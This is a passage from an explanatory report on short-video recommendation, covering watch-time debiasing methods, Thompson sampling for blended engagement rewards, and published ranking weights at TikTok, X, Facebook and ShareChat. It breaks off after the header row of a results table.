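The theory also assumes that C is independent of the video's length. That is doubtful, because a short video is rarely just the opening of a longer one. A 15-second joke ends with the punchline, and viewers who loved it might well have stopped watching a one-minute version before the end.

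### Comparing viewers of the same video

*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces length groups with narrower comparisons. The method, developed at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, calculates two percentiles for each view. One ranks the watch time against other people's watch times on the same video. The other ranks it against the same person's past watch times on videos of similar length.

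The method combines the two percentiles by converting each to a position on a bell curve, adding the positions, dividing the sum by √2 and converting the result back to a percentile. A view at the 80th percentile for the video and the 60th for the person gets a combined percentile of about 78. If both are at the 80th, the result is about 88, because the two comparisons support each other.

Ranking watch times by percentile among people who watched the same video removes the effect of length, because they all had the same number of seconds available. It also removes the effect of quality, because the percentiles average about 50% for every video. They show who liked a video more than other viewers did, but not whether it is better than another video. Comparing a person's watch time with their own history keeps the information about quality.

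The team tested all three versions live against the existing system:

| Comparison | Watch time | Videos finished | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the same video's viewers | +0.06% | +0.75% | −0.19% |
| With the same person's history | +0.25% | +1.33% | −0.43% |
| Both | +0.32% | +1.11% | −0.86% |

Comparing only with the same video's viewers added the least watch time, as one would expect if it discards differences in quality.

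On KuaiRand, the combined version had an average error of 18.1 seconds with the simplest network, compared with 19.8 for D2Q and 20.3 for the counterfactual model. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues had found that the counterfactual model did better than D2Q on data from the same source. Such small differences seem to depend a lot on how each team prepares the data and sets up the rival methods.

### Labels for a "successful watch"

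A platform can also correct for length while keeping a yes-or-no outcome if it makes the watch-time threshold depend on video length. Saket and colleagues compared several such labels. One sorts videos into five length groups and sets thresholds from past watch times in each group. Another requires watch time in seconds to exceed log(1 + length). With natural logarithms, that is about 3 seconds for a 20-second video and 6 seconds for a 400-second video, so it does little more than filter out skips.

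In *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) describe a causal approach by other researchers that builds labels from quantiles of watch time. It estimates the probability that a view passes a given quantile within a group of comparable videos, such as those of similar length. Comparing views within a group is meant to separate the effect of the viewer's interest from that of video length, but this works only if the videos in the group are otherwise alike.

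To test the ShareChat labels, Saket and colleagues trained a recommender on each one and measured how often it scored videos that people liked above videos they didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. No label predicted likes well. The logarithmic label, the simplest correction, was best at 58.5%, and the one based on five length groups got 54.9%. Some of the labels also correlated with whether users returned to the app, but only weakly, at about 0.12 after seven days.

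### Predicting the whole distribution

Since a single average hides so much, several recent models predict the probability of every possible watch time. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues built one called EGMN, which mixes two kinds of curves. An exponential curve, which is highest at zero and falls quickly, represents the skips. Several bell curves represent other common stopping points, such as the end of the video. The probability density at time t is

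p(t) = w₀ λe^(−λt) + w₁N(t; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w_K N(t; μ_K, σ_K²)

Here N is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the exponential curve has a mean of 1/λ, and the weights w add up to 1. A neural network predicts these numbers for each person and video. For the 60-second video that 40% of people finish, it might give the exponential curve a weight of 0.6 and a mean of 2 seconds, and one bell curve a weight of 0.4 and a mean of 60 seconds. The expected watch time is still 25.2 seconds, but the model also predicts that about 40% of viewers will pass any threshold between 10 and 50 seconds.

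In a seven-day live test at Xiaohongshu, EGMN raised watch time by 0.68% and the number of videos viewed by 0.19% compared with CREAD, a method that sorts watch times into bins. Likes and similar actions hardly changed.

Gulevskaia and colleagues then tested EGMN on 282 million views from the Russian social network VK, where they work. It ordered 65.9% of pairs correctly, against 70.7% for a model that simply predicted seconds. Some of EGMN's bell curves had shrunk to spikes around individual training examples, which improves the fit to past data but does not help predict new views.

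The paper's own version, HEGM, first predicts whether a person will skip the video, then separately predicts how long those who don't skip will watch. It also starts training with the bell curves spread out evenly. HEGM ordered 71.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.4% without the even start.

HEGM's live test lasted six weeks, and for the last two the team swapped the groups to check that the effects followed the model. During the first month:

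| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Videos per session | +9.3% |
| Skips within 3 seconds | −6.2% |
| Dislikes | −8.3% |
| Shares | +14.6% |
| Likes | +0.1% |
| Total viewing time | 0.0% |

If VK had judged the test by total viewing time alone, it would have seen no benefit from HEGM. But people saw more videos in the same time and skipped fewer of them. Dislikes fell and shares rose, which suggests that people were happier with the selection, although likes hardly changed. HEGM does not correct for video length, so these gains came from better predictions alone.

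*Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called DSI that sorts views into four types: those that end early, midway or within 10% of the video's full length, and those that run longer. DSI predicts the probability and timing of each type, then condenses these predictions into 27 numbers that other parts of a recommender can use. The data can't show whether a view ran past the full length because the viewer chose to replay the video or because it looped automatically.

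These are average errors in seconds from the teams' own offline tests. KuaiRec is another public dataset from Kuaishou.

| Model | Data | Predicting seconds directly | Best rival | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMN | Xiaohongshu | 25.5 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| EGMN | KuaiRec | 4.73 | 4.43 | 4.20 |
| HEGM | VK | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| HEGM | KuaiRec | 4.65 | 4.43 | 4.49 |
| DSI | KuaiRec | 4.45 | 3.83 | 3.51 |
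| DSI | KuaiRand | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| DSI | WeChat | 14.1 | 13.3 | 12.9 |

The tests compared EGMN with five other models, DSI with nine, and HEGM with three or four, depending on the data. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the teams split the data differently. The HEGM team trained on earlier views and tested on later ones, as a live system has to. The DSI team split the views at random, which makes the test easier. *FlowTime* (2026) presents another model of the whole distribution, along with a software library for standardised comparisons.

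It is also unclear how much of DSI's advantage comes from predicting a distribution. When Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the 27 numbers with just the predicted mean and its ratio to the video's length, keeping everything else the same, the error on KuaiRec rose only from 3.53 to 3.61 seconds. On KuaiRand, the difference was within the random variation between training runs. The distribution seems most useful when a platform needs several different predictions from one model. On VK's data, HEGM was clearly better than direct prediction at identifying views of more than a minute.

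### Does a length-corrected measure reveal interest?

Corrections for length often assume that the same relative watch time means the same interest at any length. The likes and forwards counted by Zhao, Cai and colleagues contradict this, since finishing a long video went with more of both than finishing a short one. People who finish long videos may be more interested, or they may have more time to press the button. Either way, a score that treats all finished videos alike misses this difference in behavior.

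Ranking by percentiles within length groups also assumes that long and short videos are equally worthwhile on average. But length often varies with subject. On ShareChat, videos about news and politics were longer than those in other categories, so a length group compares news mostly with other news. If people value news more than short jokes, the correction removes that real difference along with the distortion.

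Such a ranking gives creators less reason to pad their videos. A creator who stretches an eight-minute video to twelve competes with other twelve-minute videos, so the extra minutes bring no automatic advantage. Converting the percentile back to seconds, as D2Q does, restores some of the reward for padding.

Watch time contains some information about explicit reactions. Liu, Liu and colleagues used DSI's 27 numbers to help predict whether a person would like, forward or comment on a video or follow its creator. The chance that the model scored a view with such a reaction above a view without one rose from about 67% to 69%. The improvement is small, and most viewers never react.

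The live tests of D2Q, the counterfactual model and relative advantage recorded only behaviour, so they show that the corrections increase viewing but not that the corrected scores measure interest. A more direct test would be to have people rate short and long videos, then check whether videos with equal corrected scores get equal ratings.

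## How can one Bayesian model learn from several signals at once?

Watch time leaves out other things that viewers do. Someone may finish a video and like it, or watch for a minute and then press "not interested". Platforms often combine such signals into a blended reward, which is a weighted sum:

r = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_k y_k

Each y is one signal recorded for an impression, and each w is the weight the platform gives that signal. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) used this form for shopping feeds at JD.com in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*. Their signals were clicks, scrolling depth and the time until the user's next visit.

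Suppose a platform gives a qualified view a weight of 1, a like 2 and "not interested" −5. After 1,000 impressions each, the thumbnails A and B score as follows:

| Signal | Weight | Count for A | Count for B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified view | 1 | 25 | 36 | 25 | 36 |
| Like | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| "Not interested" | −5 | 3 | 1 | −15 | −5 |
| Total | | | | 20 | 43 |

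The averages are 0.020 and 0.043 points per impression. A single impression can now earn anything from −5 to 3 points, so the Beta update for successes and failures no longer applies directly. Several methods get around this, and some learn much faster than others.

### A Beta posterior for each signal

Each signal on its own is still a yes-or-no outcome, so the system can keep a separate Beta posterior for each one. Starting from Beta(1, 1), B has Beta(37, 965) for qualified views, Beta(7, 995) for likes and Beta(2, 1000) for "not interested". At each impression, the system does the following:

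1. For every arm, draw one rate from each of its posteriors. For B, the draws might be 0.035, 0.007 and 0.002.
2. Combine the draws using the weights: 0.035 + 2 × 0.007 − 5 × 0.002 = 0.039.
3. Show the arm with the highest combined draw.
4. Update each of that arm's posteriors with what the viewer did.

B wins about 93% of these draws, hardly more than the 92% it won on qualified views alone. Its score is now 2.15 times A's, up from 1.44 times, but the blend is also much noisier, mainly because of the four presses of "not interested". Each press counts for five points, and uncertainty about how often people press the button makes up 57% of the variance in the difference between the two scores.

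The effect of flat priors on a blended score depends on the weights. Flat priors set every expected rate to 50%, so a new thumbnail starts with an expected score of 0.5 + 1 − 2.5 = −1. It would beat B on about 29% of draws, compared with 96% when only qualified views counted. Priors based on past data avoid this problem here too.

### Signals that occur together

Drawing the rates separately assumes that the signals are independent, but people who like a video have usually watched it. The variance of the blended reward depends on such links:

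Var(r) = Σ wᵢ² Var(yᵢ) + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where the second sum runs over every pair of signals. Separate draws leave that sum out. If two signals with positive weights tend to occur together, the draws vary too little and the system becomes confident too soon. If people often watch for 30 seconds and then press "not interested", the weights have opposite signs, so the draws vary too much.

A system can account for these links by counting combinations of signals. Suppose that everyone who liked the video had a qualified view, and that nobody who pressed "not interested" did. The impressions then fall into four categories:

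| What the viewer did | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 972 | 963 |
| Qualified view only | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Qualified view and like | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| "Not interested" | −5 | 3 | 1 |

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. Its update is just as simple, since each impression adds 1 to the count for its category. The system draws a full set of category probabilities, multiplies each by its category's points and adds the results. With a prior count of 1 in each category, B wins about 91% of draws. That is slightly less than with separate posteriors, because the model now accounts for likes and views coinciding.

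*Bandit Algorithms Based on Thompson Sampling for Bounded Reward Distributions* (Riou and Honda, 2020) proposed this kind of Thompson sampling for rewards that take a fixed set of values, but its guarantee weakened exponentially as the number of values grew. *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* (Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) removed that dependence and proved that in the long run the method's regret grows as slowly as any algorithm's can. The number of combinations can still be a practical problem, since three yes-or-no signals have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024.

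### A Gaussian posterior on the blended value

A simpler option is to calculate r for every impression and learn only its average. The system represents that average by a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If the prior has mean m₀ and variance v₀, and n impressions have an average reward of r̄, the posterior has variance v and mean m, where

1/v = 1/v₀ + n/σ²

m = v × (m₀/v₀ + n r̄/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of r across impressions. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed mean, and the prior has the same weight as σ²/v₀ impressions. For A, σ² is about 0.14. A prior with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would have the weight of about 350 impressions and would move A's estimate from 0.020 to about 0.023.

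With a very wide prior, the posterior is centred on the observed average and has a variance of σ²/n. A's posterior then has a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.012, while B's has a mean of 0.043 and a standard deviation of 0.010. B's draw is higher than A's about 93% of the time. Correlated signals need no separate treatment, because σ² comes from the combined reward and already includes the effect of their correlation.

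The update assumes that σ² is known and that the average reward roughly follows a bell curve. Neither holds for a new item, because most impressions earn zero points. B has a 69% chance of getting no signal in its first ten impressions. If that happens, a system that estimates σ² from those ten impressions will get zero and treat B's value as certain. Engineers can avoid this by taking σ² from the records of similar items.

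In *TSMOO*, Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with the zeros at Amazon by averaging observations in groups before updating the Gaussian posteriors, because averages over large groups follow a bell curve much more closely than single observations do. The system then subtracted the average of a control group from the same period, so that a busy weekend didn't make one option look better than another.

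### Turning the reward into a coin flip

Agrawal and Goyal showed how to keep the original Beta update for any reward between 0 and 1, by using the reward as the probability of success in a coin flip. For the blend above:

1. Rescale the reward to r′ = (r + 5)/8, so that −5 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability r′. A qualified view without a like has r = 1, so the probability is 0.75.
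3. Add 1 to a for heads, or 1 to b for tails.

The coin flip preserves each arm's average reward, so an arm whose rescaled rewards average 0.63 gets heads 63% of the time. Correlation between signals doesn't bias this average, because the flip uses each impression's total reward. The proof that regret grows only logarithmically therefore also applies to these rewards.

In this example, though, the method learns extremely slowly. An impression without a signal has r′ = 0.625, so the most common outcome, which reveals little about either thumbnail, becomes a coin flip with a 62.5% chance of heads. The expected number of heads in 1,000 flips is 627.5 for A and 630.4 for B. With those counts, B would win only about 55% of draws. The platform would need about 120 times as many impressions to be as sure as with the Gaussian posterior.

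The large negative weight causes most of this loss. If the blend contained only qualified views and likes, an impression without a signal would have r′ = 0 and always count as a failure. The coin flip would then need only about 1.7 times as many impressions as the Gaussian method.

Rounding to a finer scale reduces the noise. Riou and Honda divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps and randomly round each reward up or down to the nearest step boundary, with probabilities that keep the average the same. The coin flip is the coarsest version, with a single step from 0 to 1. With eight steps, every possible reward in the example falls exactly on a boundary and needs no random rounding.

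### Fractional counts

Russo and colleagues write the Beta update as adding r to a and 1 − r to b. The arithmetic also works for fractions, but skipping the coin flip and adding 0.75 to a and 0.25 to b after a qualified view would give a posterior with the right mean and, generally, the wrong width.

A Beta posterior has the right width for yes-or-no outcomes, which vary more than any other reward between 0 and 1 with the same average. For rewards that vary less, it overstates the uncertainty. Converted back to points, A's posterior would have a standard deviation of 0.12, ten times the 0.012 that the data support. The sampler would keep showing A and B almost equally often long after it had enough data to choose. Coin flips produce an equally wide posterior, but that width is correct because the flips add noise.

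Fractional counts can also make the posterior too narrow if the engineers don't rescale the reward. Suppose they count each like as two extra successes and ignore "not interested". A then has 35 successes, and its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.0058. The correct figure is about 0.0080. The error arises because the model treats one person who watches and likes a video as three independent observations.

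This scheme handles negative weights even worse. Counting each "not interested" as five extra failures would add 15 failures to A's total of about 975 and lower its estimated rate by about 1.5%, but the intended penalty is 15 of A's 35 points, or 43%.

| Method | B's share of draws | Correlated signals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Beta posteriors | 93% | Treated as independent |
| Dirichlet over combinations | 91% | Counted together |
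| Gaussian on the blend | 93% | Included in σ² |
| Coin flip, with expected counts | 55% | Included in each total |
| Fractional counts, rescaled | 55% | Included, but the width is wrong |

### Watch time in two parts

A two-part model can split expected watch time as before, into the probability p of watching and the average time μ, in seconds, among those who watch. *Zero-Inflated Bandits* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2023) develops Thompson sampling for rewards that are often zero. The system draws p from one posterior and μ from another, then multiplies them.

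For the earlier example, in which A's 100 clickers watched for an average of 50 seconds and B's 60 clickers for 120, suppose the standard deviations among clickers are 60 and 100 seconds. The posteriors are then:

| Thumbnail | Posterior for p | Mean of μ | Standard deviation of μ | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(101, 901) | 50 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| B | Beta(61, 941) | 120 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

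B wins about 95% of draws. Every impression updates p, but only clicks update μ, so for a new video, the model's estimate of how often people click can be fairly precise while its estimate of how long they stay is still uncertain.

If σ² is now the variance among people who watch, the variance of watch time per impression is

pσ² + μ²p(1 − p)

The first term comes from differences in how long people watch, and the second from whether they watch at all. For B, the second term makes up about 58% of the total. Wei and colleagues argue that standard methods can explore too much or too little because they treat the zeros and the watch times as one distribution.

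The two-part model works even when clicking and watch time are related. It defines μ only for people who watched, so multiplying by p gives the correct average even if a tempting thumbnail attracts people who leave early. The Gaussian posterior for μ needs a fair number of watches, since viewing times rarely follow a bell curve. The product can also be one term in a blend, but watch time and qualified views are closely related, so drawing them separately would again understate the uncertainty.

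### Blends in large recommenders

Large recommenders usually predict each signal with a neural network instead of keeping counts. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) describes a short-video system at Meta that ranks by a weighted sum of predicted plays, comments, shares and likes. To encourage exploration, Guo, Naeff and colleagues added a bonus for topics that the system had rarely shown to a user.

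For the first three weeks of the test, one shared model learned from both groups' data, and the gain in plays faded as the control group benefited from the other group's exploration. For the next two weeks, each group had its own model, and the gain grew again. Plays rose by around 0.5%.

The whole blend gets a single bonus, which depends only on how often the system has shown a topic. The bonus doesn't grow when the platform puts more weight on a rare signal such as comments, even though this makes the blended score more uncertain. Posteriors for the individual signals, or for the blend itself, would reflect the added uncertainty.

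*Multi-Task Neural Linear Bandit for Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this. Its method uses a neural network to turn users and items into features, and simple linear models to estimate the uncertainty from those features. It then factors the uncertainty into a score that combines several signals, which can include clicks, likes, dislikes, shares and survey answers. In live experiments on a platform with billions of users, Su and colleagues found that the method explored better across the signals than the methods they compared it with.

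### More data cannot settle the weights

These posteriors all describe behaviour, such as how often people watch, like or press "not interested". The platform supplies the weights as fixed numbers, and the model has no uncertainty about them.

If the platform also gives each click a weight of w, A's 100 clicks and B's 60 bring their totals to 20 + 100w and 43 + 60w. The totals are equal when w = 0.575.

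| Weight on a click | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 61 |
| 0.575 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 120 | 103 |

With a weight of 1, Thompson sampling would gradually learn to prefer A, and after 100,000 impressions at the same rates it would choose A almost every time, whereas with a weight of 0.3 it would come to prefer B just as strongly. The impressions are evidence of how many people click, but not of how many clicks should make up for one press of "not interested".

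### Keeping other signals above a floor

A platform can avoid setting such an exchange rate by maximising one signal and requiring the others to stay above a floor. For an unwanted signal, the floor becomes a ceiling. Suppose the platform wants as many clicks as possible, but only from thumbnails that draw "not interested" on at most 0.2% of impressions. Constrained Thompson sampling then works as follows:

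1. For every arm, draw a click-through rate and a "not interested" rate from their posteriors.
2. Set aside every arm whose "not interested" draw is above 0.2%.
3. Show the remaining arm with the highest click-through draw.
4. Update both of that arm's posteriors.

A's observed rate of "not interested" is 0.3%, and B's is 0.1%. With so few presses, it is still uncertain which thumbnails meet the requirement. A's draw passes about 14% of the time, and A then wins on clicks. B passes while A fails about 51% of the time. In the other 35%, neither passes, so the system needs a fallback, such as choosing at random. After 10,000 impressions each at the same rates, A would pass about 1% of the time and B 99%, so A would rarely be chosen, however large its lead in clicks.

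Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) set the floor relative to an existing policy in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*. They worked on video uploads at Facebook, where higher quality makes files larger and uploads more likely to fail. They wanted to raise quality without lowering reliability by more than a chosen fraction. Their method samples one model of both outcomes, uses it to estimate the reliability of the old policy and of each alternative, and picks the highest-quality alternative that meets the floor. The model can be joint, which would allow for correlation between quality and reliability.

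The floor applies to each decision separately, because in an average across all uploads, good results for everyone else could offset a fall in reliability for people with high-quality videos. In a simulation, a rival method that checked only the running total violated the per-decision floor more than 40% of the time under the looser limits. Constrained Thompson sampling mostly learned to meet the floor but still violated it occasionally, because a lucky draw can make a bad option look acceptable.

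Some platforms use constrained sampling to pick a winner at the end of a test, so what viewers experience during the test matters less. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling*, found that ordinary Thompson sampling then gives too many observations to the leading arm. Their version shows the leader only a set share of the time, such as half, and otherwise redraws until a different arm ranks first. They proved that the probability of picking the wrong arm falls exponentially, and at the fastest possible rate if that share is chosen well. The proof assumes independent signals and Gaussian rewards with known variances.

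Kalagarla and colleagues adapted this method at Amazon for experiments in which a new design must improve several business metrics before launch. When no design meets every requirement, their system favours the one that comes closest. They used data from a real experiment to simulate two-week tests of 12 designs with two revenue metrics. A test succeeded if the three designs the system recommended included a true winner.

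| Simulated situation | Constrained sampling | Sampling on one metric | Gradual elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three winners | 92–94% | 84–90% | 89–94% |
| One winner, not the best on the main metric | 47–50% | 29–37% | 48–56% |
| Three winners that start badly | 64–66% | 53–58% | 49–62% |

The constraint made the biggest difference when the design that scored best on the main metric failed on the other metric. Elimination did at least as well in that case, but its results worsened more when winning designs started badly, because it can drop designs before viewers get used to them.

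Thresholds avoid the need to decide how much of one signal is worth giving up for another, but someone still has to set the thresholds. If the ceiling on the "not interested" rate were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, both thumbnails would eventually pass and A would win on clicks.

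## How do platforms set the weights in a blend?

Large platforms rarely publish their weights, but research papers, leaks and a few releases of code show how they use them. Engineers call the usual formula a value model. It is the blended reward from the previous section, with the predicted probability of each action in place of the recorded action:

score = w₁P(action 1) + w₂P(action 2) + … + w_k P(action k)

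The recommender ranks items by this score. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged.

### YouTube and TikTok

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker in which one neural network predicts engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. The network also predicts survey answers, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). YouTube combined the predictions by weighted multiplication instead of addition, and engineers tuned the weights by hand. Because the predictions are multiplied, a near-zero prediction for one objective pulls the whole score down, however high the others are.

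TikTok's formula became public in 2021, when the New York Times reported on a leaked company document. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give it as

P(like) × w_like + P(comment) × w_comment + E[playtime] × w_playtime + P(play) × w_play

TikTok has said it weights behaviours by "their value to a user". The weights also have to convert between units, because the playtime prediction is an expected number of seconds while the other predictions are probabilities.

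Neither account gives any actual weights, and both are now historical, since either company may have changed its formula.

### What Twitter and X have published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The release included the first engagement formula that a major platform had published, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The main code contained only placeholders for the weights, which were in a separate file.

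Accounts of that file disagree about how much weight a reply gets. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, gives a reply the weight of 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like. Twitter edited the file soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference, or someone may have confused likes with retweets.

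Those weights are also out of date. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Twitter, by then called X, published a new system in January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. The version released in May added up 19 predicted actions, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") (2026) says X added the working weights on 13 August. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, also reported that the release included them.

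The most recent values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. A dash marks a value that these sources don't give.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, after 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | – | – |
| Reply to a mutual follow's post | – | 20 | 20 |
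| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" rose by 29% between August and late November, but the weight on a like rose by 42%, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. The penalty rose relative to copied links, from 2.2 to 2.8.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take an action. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post already has. Some people were therefore wrong to conclude, after the August release, that one report cancels out 468 likes because 234/0.5 = 468.

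Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With the August weights, the like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score, the reply adds 0.005 × 5 = 0.025, and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.023. All three change the score by about the same amount. If reports had the same weight as likes, with a minus sign, the chance of a report would hardly affect the ranking. A comment in the code gives this as one reason for the large weights on rare actions.

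These are the best current figures for any large platform, although outsiders can't check that the live service uses exactly the published values.

### Replies and anger on X

A large weight on replies can promote posts that people dislike, since many replies are arguments. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The posts X amplified tended to conflict with users' stated values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on later recommendations. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the weight on replies was responsible.

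Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that X had changed it in July 2026. According to Bier, the change gave replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but X published no data on the effect. The code suggests a smaller boost. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. The weight on replies to strangers' posts stayed at 5, so any improvement probably came from friends' posts pushing strangers' posts down the feed.

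### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked internal documents to report how Facebook scored these interactions, in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people interacting were.

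The change rewarded posts that people argued about. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was helping divisive content spread and so encouraging publishers to make more of it. According to Milli and colleagues, Facebook's researchers reported that European political parties felt the change had "forced them to skew negative". One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, according to the Journal. That admission is unflattering, which makes it somewhat more credible, although parties have a motive to blame the algorithm for their own tone. Facebook staff also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

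The emoji reactions caused trouble of their own. Facebook had given all of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when it introduced them. Staff later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced what happened next in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*:

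| When | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

After the last cut, Facebook's data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. This result is stronger evidence than the earlier link between anger and misinformation because it comes from changing the weight.

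Facebook changed how it ranked civic and health posts. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting them for the chain of reshares it expected them to set off. In 2021, it also removed "all weight" from predicted comments and shares for civic posts, according to a document that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Their paper draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Two platforms besides Facebook also ranked civic and health content differently from other content, and several participants had found that engagement and quality were more negatively related in those subjects.

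Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, defended the 2018 change. He told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to track down such exploits. He is right that people will exploit any value model, but that doesn't explain why Facebook counted an angry reaction in a post's favour for three years.

### Judgement and live experiments

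At most platforms, employees choose the weights. They use A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli and colleagues. An engineer might raise the weight on shares by 20% for a random group of users, compare the group with everyone else after two weeks, and keep the change if the results look good.

"Good" can mean different things at different levels of a company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

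| Level | Typical measure | Typical period |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Daily users, revenue | Ongoing |
| A team's combined changes | Users and quality, against a group without the changes | 6–12 months |
| One proposed change | Clicks, impressions and quality in an A/B test | 1–2 weeks |
| The value model | Predicted clicks, likes and so on | Each ranking |

A company that says it maximises daily users may therefore still approve new weights because of two weeks of clicks.

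People at the workshop shared rules of thumb about which engagements best predict that users will keep coming back. Time spent on an item is more informative than whether someone saw it, a long comment more than a short one, and a repost with text more than one without. Bookmarking an item and following its producer are also strong signals. X only partly follows this last rule, since Mick found that it gives follows a weight of 4 but bookmarks a weight of 0.

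### Learning the weights from random variation

People tuning weights by hand can try only a few of the possible blends. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of weights as a decision that a system can learn from data. The work was done at ShareChat, with a model that predicted nine signals, including likes, shares, views and the end of a session. ShareChat had set its existing weights by searching for the blend that correlated best with retention, then tuning it manually over several rounds.

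Their method works as follows:

1. Give each user a randomly varied set of weights and rank that user's feed with it.
2. Record a reward for each user, such as the number of active days.
3. For any candidate set of weights, estimate the average reward it would have earned, counting users more heavily if their own weights were close to the candidate.
4. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, and choose the candidate with the highest remaining value.

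The estimate in step 3 is

V = Σ vᵢrᵢ / Σ vᵢ

where rᵢ is a user's reward and vᵢ says how much more likely that user's weights are under the candidate policy than under the random assignment. Nobody will have received exactly the candidate weights, so the method spreads the candidate into a narrow bell curve. A wider curve takes in more users but includes some whose feeds were quite different.

Suppose three users have v = 2, 1 and 0.5 and were active on 6, 4 and 2 days. The estimate is (12 + 4 + 1)/3.5 = 4.9 days, compared with a plain average of 4. The first user supplies more than half of the total weight, so the effective sample size, by one of the paper's measures, is only 3.5/2 = 1.75 users. The method widens the uncertainty margin when this number is small, which stops it from choosing a blend because a few users happened to be active on many days.

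How engineers randomize the weights in step 1 also matters. If they draw each weight uniformly at random from a range around its current value, most draws will put at least one weight near the edge of its range. With eight weights, only about 17% of draws (0.8⁸) will have every weight in the middle 80% of its range. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing from a bell curve instead, which keeps more of the draws near the current blend, where improvements are most likely to be small and safe.

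They varied the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks. Even so, when they used retention as the reward, the estimates were so uncertain that an increase of 300% was within the plausible range. They switched to a "learnt reward", a combination of faster signals that past A/B tests had shown to move with the company's long-term goal. With that reward, the new weights showed a clear improvement over the random ones, and the team tested them live on two short-video platforms for two weeks each. The figures are 95% confidence intervals for the change from the existing weights:

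| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
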